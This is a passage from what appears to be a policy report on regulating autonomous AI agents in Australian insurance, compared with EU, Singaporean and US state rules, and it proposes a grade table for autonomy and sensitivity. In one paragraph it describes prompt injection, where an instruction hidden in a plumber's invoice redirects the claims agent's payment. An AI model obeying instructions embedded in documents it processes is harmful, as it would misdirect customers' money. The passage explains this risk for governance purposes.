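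APRA found that firms' systems for managing accounts and permissions had not yet adjusted to users that aren't people, such as AI agents. For example, if the insurer's staff need Agent C to work by Monday, someone might let it log in with a claims manager's account. The agent could then do whatever the manager can, which may include approving a A$50,000 claim, and the payment system would record its work under the manager's name.

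Firms also relied on testing at a single point in time, or on samples, and few monitored their AI systems continuously, although these systems can change and get worse. If the insurer tested Agent C twice a year, the agent would make about 8,300 payments between tests. A supplier could update the underlying model a week after a successful test, and the insurer would then be using a version it had not tested.

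The insurer might not be told about such an update. APRA saw little evidence that contracts covered model changes, rights to audit the supplier or notice of incidents. Boards relied too heavily on vendors' presentations and summaries, and did not examine risks such as unpredictable model behaviour closely enough. Many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills to check for themselves, particularly where agents were involved, so a board could have to rely on the supplier's assurance that its product was safe.

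APRA expects firms to keep an inventory of their AI tools and uses, and to assign ownership of each system from design to retirement. Firms should assess risks before release, control what agents can do and have a credible fallback wherever AI supports a critical operation. They should also monitor each use continuously, in proportion to how critical it is and how it could affect customers.

APRA also expects "human involvement for high-risk decisions", but it doesn't define a high-risk decision or specify whether a person must approve one beforehand. Declining a claim should qualify on any sensible reading, and the insurer already leaves that decision to staff. Agent C's payments are less clear. Each looks minor, but a single fault could affect many, and an insurer that assessed payments only individually would miss that risk.

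The letter adds no new legal requirements. It gives guidance on managing AI risk under APRA's prudential standards, which are binding. The existing standard on operational risk doesn't mention agents, but it treats claims processing as a critical operation of an insurer, unless the insurer can justify another view, and requires limits on how long an outage may last. If Agent C failed and nobody could process claims by hand, the insurer could breach that standard.

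### The securities regulator's letter and licence duties

On 8 May 2026, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC, 2026) wrote to financial services licensees and their directors about criminals who use powerful AI models to attack firms. The letter is not about the agents that firms themselves deploy, though it is easy to mistake for a letter on AI governance in general. ASIC stressed that its recommendations were "not new expectations".

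Some of the advice does apply to agents. ASIC told firms to review regularly who has access to their systems, and an agent with a company login has that access. An attacker could hide an instruction in a plumber's invoice, such as to send the payment to another account, and Agent C might follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and APRA lists it among the common methods of attack. ASIC also told boards that they need evidence, such as test results, audit findings and independent checks, not just assurances.

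The letter gets its legal force from the general duties of a financial services licence. Steenkamp, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), in *The clock is at a minute to midnight*, point to the A$2.5 million outcome against FIIG Securities, a bond dealer, for cyber security failures under those duties. ASIC cites the same judgment for the principle that controls must be demonstrably effective and proportionate to the size, nature and complexity of the business. Since ASIC won that case without a cyber security statute, it may be able to use the same duties against a firm with a badly controlled AI agent, without needing an AI statute.

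Insurers need a licence of this kind to handle claims, so they must do what is necessary to handle them "efficiently, honestly and fairly", whether a clerk or Agent C does the work. If Agent C were fast but routinely underpaid people who sent blurred photographs, the insurer could be handling claims efficiently but not fairly.

### Directors and senior executives

Company directors owe a personal duty under section 180 of the Corporations Act 2001 to use the care and diligence that a reasonable person would use in the same position, in a company in the same circumstances. Courts weigh the foreseeable risk of harm to the company against the possible benefits and the burden of reducing the risk. Directors do not have to understand how a language model works, and a decision to deploy Agent C is not a breach merely because it turns out badly. The Act protects honest business judgements by directors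 who have no personal interest in the matter, inform themselves to an extent they reasonably believe appropriate, and rationally believe that the decision serves the company.

That protection is weaker for a board that has seen only the vendor's slides. In the 2011 Centro case, the Federal Court held that directors had breached their duty by approving accounts that misclassified large short-term debts. The directors had relied on managers and auditors, but the court expected them to read the accounts and apply their own minds to them. The case did not involve AI, and directors have a special responsibility for financial statements. Still, a director who approves an agent that can pay out A$1.6 million a week would be wise to ask to see its test results and find out who can turn it off.

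Directors owe this duty to the company, so if Agent C misreads a policy, the claimant cannot normally sue a director under section 180. The claimant's loss matters to the duty mainly because it could harm the insurer, for example through compensation, penalties or lost reputation. Directors could therefore satisfy the duty even if a few customers suffered serious losses that were unlikely to come to light.

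The Financial Accountability Regime is more specific about who must do what. This law has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension funds since March 2025, with APRA and ASIC as joint regulators. The insurer must register its directors and most senior executives as accountable persons, and their responsibilities must together cover the whole business. The head of claims would very likely be one, although someone more junior might answer for Agent C day to day.

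Each registered executive must act with honesty, integrity and due skill, care and diligence, and must be open with the regulators. They must also take reasonable steps to prevent problems in their area from harming the insurer's financial soundness or causing a serious breach of listed financial laws. Reasonable steps include proper controls, ways to find and fix problems, and safeguards against inappropriate delegation. The head of claims would struggle to justify fewer safeguards for delegating 320 payments a week to software than for delegating them to people, even though Parliament presumably had people in mind.

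An executive who fails in these duties can lose deferred bonuses, and the regulators can disqualify them from similar roles. The regime does not require executives to guarantee that nothing will go wrong, so a bad payment would not by itself be a breach if the head of claims had set sensible limits, watched the results and stopped Agent C promptly when errors rose. The duties are harder to apply when an agent crosses departments. If technology staff maintain Agent C, the claims team uses it and the finance team releases its payments, each department's executive may believe that another is watching it.

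### Discrimination and workplace law

Federal law prohibits discrimination on grounds such as age, disability, race and sex, in areas including employment and services to the public. A firm can break it without intending to, because an apparently neutral practice may be unlawful if it unreasonably disadvantages a protected group. If Agent C more often recommends declining claims written in imperfect English, the insurer should find out whether it is disadvantaging people of particular national origins. Insurers have some exemptions, including for distinctions based on reasonable statistical evidence about age or disability, but these don't cover an agent misreading people. Workplace law is also relevant, even though none of the three agents scores staff. An employer must reduce risks to workers' health, including psychological health, as far as is reasonably practicable, and many awards and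 workplace agreements require consultation on major technological change. Both duties could apply if Agent C handled the easy claims and left staff with only distressed customers.

### Which duties grow with sensitivity or autonomy

| Source of the duty | Does it grow with the sensitivity of a decision? | Does it grow with an agent's autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Principles 1.7 to 1.9 | It starts once a decision could significantly affect someone, and does not rise after that | No, though decisions made by a program alone go in a separate category |
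| Prudential standards, with APRA's guidance | Yes, through attention to high-risk decisions and critical operations | Partly: APRA expects controls on agents but sets no levels |
| Financial services licence | Controls must suit the size, nature and complexity of the business | Not expressly |
| Directors' duty of care | Yes, so far as the company could suffer | Only as part of the foreseeable risk |
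| Financial Accountability Regime | What counts as a reasonable step depends on the matter | Not expressly |
| Discrimination law | No, it applies to small decisions in the areas it covers | No |
| Work health and safety law | Yes, precautions depend on the likelihood and degree of harm | Not expressly |

Existing law varies unevenly with the sensitivity of a decision, but none of these duties increases in fixed steps as an agent gains autonomy. That autonomy can still matter when a court or regulator asks whether the insurer took reasonable steps over payments that nobody checked.

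In its June submission on the privacy rule, the Governance Institute (2026), a professional body, asked the OAIC to read "computer program" more narrowly, as covering only programs that think, act or learn autonomously. It hoped to draw attention to decisions made without human oversight. The proposal has some merit, because a privacy policy that lists every spreadsheet could make it hard for customers to notice the one agent they would want to know about.

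The OAIC kept the broad meaning, which also matches the legislation's explanatory memorandum. If it had adopted the narrower one, and firms had treated human approval as enough to escape it, the insurer would have disclosed that Agent C makes payments but not that it helps decline claims. The customers with the most to lose would have been told the least, and any firm could have avoided disclosure by having someone nominally approve each decision. Autonomy would work better as a reason to add duties for sensitive decisions than as a test of whether any duties apply.

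## How the European Union, Singapore and US states scale a deployer's duties

The EU, Singapore and US states use different factors to decide how heavy a deployer's duties should be. Under the EU's AI Act, the main factor is what the firm uses a system for. Singapore's guidance looks first at the agent itself, including how freely it acts and whether anyone can undo its actions. California's rules don't apply if a person takes a real part in the decision, but Colorado's new law still can. None of these rules binds an insurer that operates only in Australia, although the AI Act can apply to foreign firms if people in the EU use their systems' output. The invented insurer's Agent C would be treated differently under each.

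### The EU's high-risk list

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, imposes heavy duties for "high-risk" uses and requires openness about some others, such as chatbots. For most other uses, a deployer's only general duty under the Act is to support its staff's AI literacy.

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or such a product itself, and needs an outside safety assessment. It is also high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act. *Annex III*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services. Only specific uses within each area count. Under employment, these include filtering job applications and evaluating workers' performance.

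The list of high-risk uses has one entry on insurance, for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. *The AI Act and its application in the insurance sector*, from the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, identifies the same use. Home insurance is not on the list, so Agent C would not be high-risk, even though it can pay out A$1.6 million a week without approval. Even a health insurer's claims agent might fall outside the entry, since handling a claim is not obviously risk assessment or pricing.

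If the insurer instead bought a simple tool that scored its claims staff and left every decision to a manager, that tool would be high-risk. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) confirm that human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the list.

A provider may exempt a listed system that does only a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has finished, checks past decisions for patterns or prepares for an assessment. A system that profiles people, such as a tool that scores staff, can never be exempt. Under the draft, adding a requirement for human involvement is not enough on its own to obtain the exemption. The draft also treats linked agents as one system if they serve a listed purpose together, so a firm could not avoid the rules by having one agent summarise job applications and another rank them.

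A deployer can also take on the provider's much heavier duties by accident. Suppose the insurer bought a general-purpose agent whose supplier had clearly ruled out personnel decisions, then used it to score its claims staff. Under the rule summarised in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this change of purpose would make the insurer the provider of a high-risk system. The supplier would normally have to help with documents and technical access, but not if it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

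### When the EU duties start

The EU's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is unclear whether replacing the language model inside an agent would count as a significant change. If it did, the exemption might last only a few months for many agents.

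The amendments did not change Articles 14 and 26, the Act's main provisions on human oversight. They mention agentic AI in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems, but this adds nothing to a deployer's duties.

### Oversight under Articles 14 and 26

Article 14 is mainly addressed to providers, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output and avoid trusting it too readily. They must also be able to override it or halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

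Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight of a high-risk system to be proportionate to its risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A high-risk agent that acts alone therefore needs stronger oversight than one that only advises, though the Act sets no levels. Article 14 does not apply to agents that are not high-risk, however autonomous they are.

Article 26 covers deployers. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 26*, a firm that uses a high-risk system must:

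- take appropriate measures to use it in line with the provider's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, suspend it and alert the authorities if it may pose a risk, and report serious incidents immediately;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, so far as it controls them;
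- tell workers before using the system on them, and tell people when it makes or helps make a decision about them.

For financial institutions, complying with the governance rules in EU financial services law counts as monitoring. Under other articles, a person whom a listed system significantly affects can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision, and some deployers must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start. A breach of Article 26 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. (Compensation for victims is a separate matter, partly covered by the EU's Product Liability Directive.)

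### Does this oversight work for agents?

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that these provisions suit agents badly. Article 14 assumes that an overseer can follow what a system is doing in real time and can halt or reverse it. Agents may work too fast for that, particularly when several interact, and people have a limited understanding of how agents reach decisions. An automatic emergency stop works only if someone has foreseen the event that should trigger it. Rolling a system back requires a safe state to return to, which may not exist after an agent has done something irreversible.

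The strength of this objection depends on the agent. Agent C makes 320 payments a week, or about eight an hour if it works office hours, which a trained person could follow. Stopping it would prevent further payments but not reverse those already made. If it had already paid a plumber and told the claimant that more money was coming, it is hard to say what a safe halt would be. The objection is stronger for a group of agents that exchange thousands of messages a minute. Article 14 requires overseers to have these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves some room but doesn't help a firm decide what to build.

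Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act imposes very little on deployers, even though deployers are closest to what an agent does. On their reading, a provider must design oversight measures and describe them to the deployer, but the deployer does not have to implement them. They describe the deployer's monitoring duty as passively observing the system and suspending it when a risk arises.

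Article 26 gives reasons to doubt the stronger part of this claim. Deployers must take measures to follow the instructions for use, which must describe the human oversight measures under Article 13. Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". This wording makes most sense if the deployer must implement the measures but may choose how. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge the duty to follow instructions, but doubt that it clearly extends to complex oversight mechanisms. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, which may help, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

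The criticism is still partly right, because Article 26 sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't require the deployer to check whether reviewers catch errors. If the provider of the staff-scoring tool wrote only that a manager should review each score, a trained manager who spent ten seconds on each might well comply. The quality of oversight therefore depends heavily on instructions written by a company that may never have seen the insurer's claims department.

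### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A firm may still make such decisions in some cases, such as when they are necessary for a contract with the person. The person can then ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision.

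This rule also applies to home insurance. If Agent C underpaid a claim that nobody had looked at, the claimant could probably rely on Article 22. The article is less certain to cover the 80 claims that staff decline each week, because a person makes the final decision. But in 2023 the Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An insurer whose staff almost always follow Agent C's advice could not safely assume that staff sign-off takes those decisions outside the rule.

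### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has developed guidance specifically for AI agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information announced it in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version, dated 20 May 2026, added case studies and advice on multi-agent systems, third-party agents and people's tendency to trust automated output too much, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

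The framework advises a firm to assess and limit the risks before deploying an agent, keep people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. In the risk assessment, how bad an error could be depends on factors such as how well the field of work tolerates mistakes, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether its actions are reversible. The likelihood of an error depends on factors such as the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and the agent's exposure to untrusted material.

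In the earlier loss formula, reversibility and data sensitivity mostly affect L, the loss from each error. Complexity and untrusted material affect e, the share of actions that are wrong. Autonomy can affect both e and c, the share of errors that a person catches in time. Agent C scores badly on several factors because it can send money, handles personal data and reads invoices from strangers. Agent A reads some of the same material, but it only drafts notes for staff to accept.

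The framework also recommends checkpoints at which an agent must stop for a person's approval, for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour. A firm or user can add others, such as a spending limit. The January version gave payments as an example of an irreversible action. Agent C's limit of A$5,000 already works as a checkpoint, but an insurer that followed the framework might add another for unusual claims below that limit. If a plumber charged A$4,800 for a job that usually costs A$600, a person would review the claim before Agent C paid it.

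CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes the framework as a best-practice guide. It is voluntary and carries no penalty, although ordinary Singaporean law, including data protection law, still applies to a firm's agents. Firms decide for themselves what counts as high-stakes, a weakness shared by Australia's Guidance for AI Adoption. The advantage of this approach is that Singapore could revise its advice after four months. In the EU, the AI Act's main duties on deployers of high-risk systems will not start until more than six years after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021.

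### California and Colorado

The two American states come close to opposite answers on decisions in which a person takes part.

California's privacy agency completed its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. Firms that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the firm uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

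Where the rules apply, the firm must notify people beforehand, explain on request how the technology reached its decision about them, and carry out a risk assessment. It must also let them opt out, with some exceptions, including one for firms that offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, and it included insurance among the significant decisions. The agency dropped both provisions. The final list covers financial and lending services, housing, education, employment and health care. It defines financial services in terms such as loans and deposit accounts, so Agent C would very probably fall outside it.

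Colorado retreated further. Its 2024 AI Act, which never took effect, would have regulated high-risk systems in general. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies to consequential decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay it. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out that the new law drops the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes what remains as mainly transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review.

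Colorado's law applies if automated decision-making technology "materially influences" a consequential decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) says the technology's output can be a recommendation or a score, so the law can apply even when a person decides. The affected person has a right to human review afterwards. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) says the law covers insurance. An insurer would still have to check for exemptions, because the 2024 law treated insurers as compliant if they were subject to a separate Colorado statute on insurers' use of algorithms.

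California's approach rewards a firm for putting a competent person in charge of each decision. That may protect people better than a notice would if the person reviews each case properly, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether they do. Colorado's approach removes much of the incentive to add a nominal reviewer, but it also gives a firm less credit for adding a good one and leaves room for argument about how much influence is "material".

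### Agent C under each set of rules

| Rules | Trigger | Main duties | Role of a person | Records | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A use on the high-risk list, or in certain products | Follow instructions, monitor, report incidents, notify people | Must oversee the system, but does not change whether a use is listed | Logs for at least six months | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
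| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with significant effects | Have a lawful ground and let people contest the decision | Real involvement takes a decision outside the rule | General records of data processing | €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| Singapore's framework | None; the firm assesses its own risk | Advice to limit access, test and monitor | Approves actions at checkpoints | Logging advised | None |
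| California | Technology replaces human judgement in a listed decision | Notice, explanation, opt-out or appeal, risk assessment | Real involvement takes a decision outside the rules | Two years for people's requests; at least five for risk assessments | About US$2,700 per violation, or US$8,000 if intentional |
| Colorado | Technology materially influences a listed decision | Notice, explanation, correction, human review | Does not by itself take a decision outside the law | Three years | Probably US$20,000 per violation, as under the 2024 law |

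If the insurer ran the same business in each place, its home insurance would fall outside the EU's high-risk list and very probably outside California's rules. Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply to Agent C's payments, and Singapore's advice covers both payments and recommendations. Colorado's law would probably apply to the recommendations if the insurer had no exemption and a declined claim counted as a consequential decision.

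Colorado would then impose the most specific duties. The insurer would have to tell claimants about the technology beforehand, and give those it turned down a plain explanation and a way to correct wrong data. If one in ten of the 80 people with declined claims asked for a review each week, somebody would have to reconsider eight claims a week. In the EU, the insurer would need staff who could handle challenges to automated payments. Singapore would advise it to decide which payments should wait for approval.

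California and Colorado differ most in how human review affects whether their rules apply. If California's rules did cover home insurance, they would not apply to Agent C's 80 recommendations as long as an assessor properly examined each one, but they would still apply to the 320 payments. In Colorado, the same review would not be enough to exclude the recommendations.

Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* reports the state's three-year record-keeping period. Agent C handles about 20,800 claims a year, so the insurer could have to keep records on about 62,400 claims at any time. The EU's six-month minimum, if it applied, would cover about 10,400.

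The EU's maximum penalty depends on the size of the firm, whereas the American penalties can grow with the number of people affected. If Colorado kept the 2024 penalty and a court treated each claimant as a separate violation, one week of defective notices to the 80 people with declined claims could in theory cost US$1.6 million. In Singapore, an insurer would face no penalty just for ignoring the framework.

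## Grading each agent by its autonomy and the sensitivity of its decisions

None of these laws or frameworks gives a private firm a ready-made scale that covers both how freely an agent acts and how much its decisions matter, so a firm that wants its precautions to grow with both has to build its own. The scale can be simple, but the firm should apply it the same way to every agent, and an outsider should be able to see why each agent got its grade.

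A workable procedure has six steps:

1. List each kind of decision the agent makes, including those it only recommends.
2. Rate the agent's autonomy over each kind, going by how staff have actually set up the software.
3. Rate the sensitivity of each kind by what a plausible mistake could do to the person worst affected.
4. Combine the two ratings into a grade.
5. Write down the reasons and who agreed to them.
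6. Name the changes that would call for a new grade.

The invented insurer already has its list, which shows Agent C's payments and its recommended refusals separately. Rating the entries and combining the ratings are harder, but researchers have published several schemes that help with parts of this work.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, measure autonomy by the role left for the user, meaning whoever gave the agent its task. In a claims department their five levels might look like this:

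| Level | User's role | How the agent would handle a claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | An assessor runs the claim and calls on the agent for single jobs, such as summarising an invoice |
| 2 | Collaborator | The assessor and the agent share the work, and the assessor can take over any part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the claim and asks for the assessor's judgement, such as whether a crack looks like storm damage |
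| 4 | Approver | The agent runs the claim and stops only when it is stuck or needs sign-off for something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | The agent settles the claim; the assessor can read its logs and switch it off, but cannot steer it |

On this view, autonomy is a design choice. The paper takes one agent, with the same model and tools, through all five levels on the same request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI. Only the user's role changes. Lassiter and Bent instead define autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, which is closer to a measure of skill. A firm grading its agents needs to treat autonomy as a design choice, because it can set an agent's freedom to act but can't do much about the model's skill.

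The scale doesn't measure the consequences of a mistake, so an agent that renames files and one that settles claims, both running overnight, could both be at level 5. Level 4 is also very broad, since it could include an agent that needs sign-off for all 320 payments a week and one that needs it for only three of them. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a level 4 agent can be about as risky as a level 5 agent if a simple approval is the only check on it. They also allow the user to be another AI agent, so a firm that borrows the scale should specify that its approvers are people.

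The paper sketches a proposed test for assigning levels but reports no results from it. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, then adds more help in each round until the agent reaches a target accuracy. Suppose the target were 95%, and Agent C scored 88% alone, 93% with approvals and 96% when it could also consult an assessor. It would then be a level 3 agent.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the autonomy levels to 30 commercial agents, using public information rather than experiments. Chat assistants were mostly at levels 1 to 3, and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. Platforms for building business agents were at level 1 or 2 while a customer designed an agent, but the finished agents often ran at levels 3 to 5. HubSpot's agents, for example, need approval for actions by default but can act without it when a change in the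 data triggers them. The insurer therefore can't copy a level from a supplier's brochure and has to check its own settings. The index shows that the levels can describe real products, but not that agents at higher levels go wrong more often, because nobody tracked the harm they caused.

### Capability and permission

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil rate what an agent can do separately from what it is allowed to do. They compare agents to employees, who may be able to do a task alone but still need approval first.

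Their capability scale runs from C1 to C5. A C1 system returns a result when called, a C3 agent plans and uses tools to complete a task a person has defined, and a C5 agent could run a whole operation. The scale of permitted autonomy runs from A1 to A5. At A1, people do the work and call on the agent for single tasks. At A2 the agent advises them, and at A3 it acts under supervision. At A4 it pursues a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each step, and at A5 it makes decisions under policies people set beforehand.

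An agent's capability limits its autonomy, so a C4 agent can have at most A4. Reviewers then decide whether the risk at that level is acceptable, considering the possible impact, who would be accountable and whether anyone could reverse the agent's actions. If the risk is too high, they choose a lower level. If it is too high even at A1, the firm should redesign the system.

ExxonMobil has applied the scheme to two systems it uses. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Zheng and colleagues rated it C4 but allowed it only A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other systems that rely on the data. They accepted A3 because staff can check the output against a reliable record and reverse a repair. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. They rated it C3 but allowed it only A2, so it can advise but not act. Nobody can undo a wrong choice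 of equipment once the equipment is down a well, and staff have no independent record to check the advice against.

The drilling-data system is also a good reason to grade agents that work together as a group. Each of its agents was only C3, but together they could find a gap, diagnose the cause and start the repair, which made the whole system C4.

The scheme is weakest at deciding how much risk is acceptable. ExxonMobil uses an existing company questionnaire for this, and the paper advises other firms to use whatever they already have. The scheme would not help an insurer judge how serious a refused claim is. The paper gives no error rates for either system and does not establish whether different reviewers would choose the same level. Even so, separating the two scales helps any firm that rents its models. When a supplier releases a better model, Agent C may become able to handle A$50,000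 claims, but its limit stays at A$5,000 until somebody decides to raise it.

### What the agent can change

In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) adapt the five user roles and plot them against what they call agency, meaning what an agent can perceive and affect. At level 1, an agent can only work on material someone gives it. Level 2 adds safe internal tools, and level 3 lets the agent read outside sources without changing them. At level 4, it can make changes that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft. At level 5, it can make changes that are hard to undo, including payments and final submissions.

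The more freely an agent acts, the fewer chances people have to correct it, so a very autonomous agent should have narrower powers. An agent that continuously scans new legislation is workable because it only reads. A powerful agent is also workable if a person must trigger each step. An agent that makes payments or submits filings by itself is difficult because it combines autonomy with power. The paper draws curves through equally workable combinations of the two, but these are sketches not based on data.

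Whether an action can be reversed depends on the action itself, not on who approves it. A bank transfer is just as hard to recover when a manager has signed it. A firm can instead change the action, for example by having the agent create a pending payment that takes effect only after a separate step confirms it. Safin and Balta call this write staging.

The paper illustrates the scheme with two public-sector systems and leaves empirical testing to future work. Its examples show how much judgement goes into calling an action reversible. One system sorts incoming documents and emails them to the right office, and the paper classes these emails as reversible because a colleague can correct a misdirected one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. Both positions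 are reasonable, since a refusal letter, unlike a misdirected document, can't be taken back once the claimant has read it.

In the other system, which matches projects with public funding, an agent writes the eligibility rules. Staff could correct a faulty rule later, but by then an applicant might have missed the deadline. The scale records only whether someone can restore the data, so a firm also needs to know whether the affected person can recover from the error.

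Payments of any size are at the top of the agency scale, so Agent B's A$200 refunds would rank alongside Agent C's A$5,000 claims. The two agents would also get about the same level on the other autonomy scales, since both pay without approval. But a wrong payment by Agent C can cost 25 times as much as one by Agent B.

### Four grades for the insurer

The insurer therefore rates each agent's autonomy and the sensitivity of its decisions separately, each on a three-level scale, and looks up the agent's grade in a table. The grades are illustrative, and no law or standard uses them.

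| | Sensitivity 1: small and easily put right | Sensitivity 2: material money or personal data | Sensitivity 3: significant effect on a person, or irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Autonomy 1:** recommends | Grade 1 | Grade 1 | Grade 3 |
| **Autonomy 2:** acts after approval | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
| **Autonomy 3:** acts alone | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |

Three levels of autonomy are enough because an auditor can tell them apart by checking the settings that control whether the agent can act at all and, if so, whether a person must approve the action first.

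Sensitivity takes more judgement. "Personal data" can't mean every decision that uses a customer's name, or almost everything would be at level 2. It means a decision that could expose or corrupt information that matters to someone. "Irreversible" refers to the harm rather than the transaction. The insurer may never recover a mistaken A$200 refund, but it can absorb the loss and no customer is worse off. If a family sells a damaged house cheaply after a wrongly refused claim, a later cheque may not put things right. (Singapore's framework has further factors, such as exposure to untrusted material, which the insurer can note in its reasons.)

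Canadian federal departments weigh similar factors when they automate decisions about people. They must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire that assigns one of four impact levels based partly on how long an effect lasts and whether it is reversible. In an older version, the Secretariat described the decisions with the least impact as "reversible and brief" and those with very high impact as "irreversible and perpetual".

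| Decision | Autonomy | Sensitivity | Grade | What would call for a new grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A drafts a file note | 1 | 2 | 1 | Assessors start refusing claims on the strength of its notes |
| Agent B pays a refund of up to A$200 | 3 | 1 | 2 | A higher limit |
| Agent C pays a claim of up to A$5,000 | 3 | 2 | 3 | A higher limit, or power to pay much less than the customer claimed |
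| Agent C recommends refusing a claim | 1 | 3 | 3 | Power to refuse the claim itself |

Agent C is at grade 3 for both payments and refusals. It has more autonomy over payments, where the insurer can usually correct an underpayment by paying the rest, and less over refusals, where more is at stake. If the insurer let Agent C refuse claims alone, refusals would move to grade 4.

The grade for payments can be challenged, because a low payment is in effect a partial refusal that nobody approved. A strict grader could also argue that A$5,000 matters a great deal to most households, so every payment belongs at sensitivity 3 and therefore grade 4. The insurer has a better case for grade 3 if Agent C pays without staff approval only when it pays all or nearly all of the amount claimed, and sends larger cuts to staff as recommendations.

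The written reasons should include arguments like this one as well as the numbers. An entry for Agent C might record that the agent pays up to A$5,000 on its own, that any cut of more than A$500 goes to an assessor, and that the head of claims proposed sensitivity 2 and the risk team agreed.

### Why adding up scores misleads

A table is less simple than adding the two ratings, but it can separate decisions that a sum would treat as equal. Agent B's refunds score 3 for autonomy and 1 for sensitivity, while Agent C's recommended refusals score 1 and 3. Both pairs have the same sum (4), average (2) and product (3), yet a mistaken refusal does far more harm than a mistaken refund. Multiplication makes sense for calculating expected loss, where the terms are real quantities such as errors and dollars. The ratings only put decisions in order, so a sensitivity of 3 is not necessarily three times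 as bad as a sensitivity of 1.

Long questionnaires have the same weakness, because the most important answers can have too little effect on the total. The Canadian tool has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and the percentage score determines the level. Questions about impact account for 52 of those points, and the type of decision for another 8. A system that scored the maximum in both areas and zero elsewhere would have 60 points, or about 36%, which is only Level II, "moderate impact". In practice, a system with such serious effects would also score points for its data and design.

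The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also takes 15% off the score if a department's answers about safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points. A system with 95 points would fall from 56% to 48%, and so from Level III to Level II. Rewarding care is sensible, but it is odd for planned safeguards to lower the level that determines which safeguards the department needs.

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, avoid relying on averages for this reason. They score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, and a single 3 puts it in the highest of three tiers. Their typical decision-support system averages 1.42, below the 1.5 threshold for medium risk, but it is rated high-risk because it may use regulated data such as medical records. However, four of the paper's seven agent types end up in the highest tier and none in the lowest, which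 gives a firm little help in deciding which agents to review first. With a table, the insurer can choose the grade for each combination of autonomy and sensitivity, so Agent B's high autonomy raises its grade without giving it the highest one.

### Why a human approver does not make a decision minor

Under the insurer's table, making Agent C wait for approval before it refused a claim would lower its grade from 4 to 3, and more approval steps wouldn't lower it further. Approval reduces the number of mistakes that get through, but it doesn't make the remaining ones less serious. Suppose four of the 80 refusals Agent C recommends each week are wrong, and staff overrule two of the 80. Even if both of the overruled refusals were among the four wrong ones, two households a week, or about 100 a year, would still lose money they were owed.

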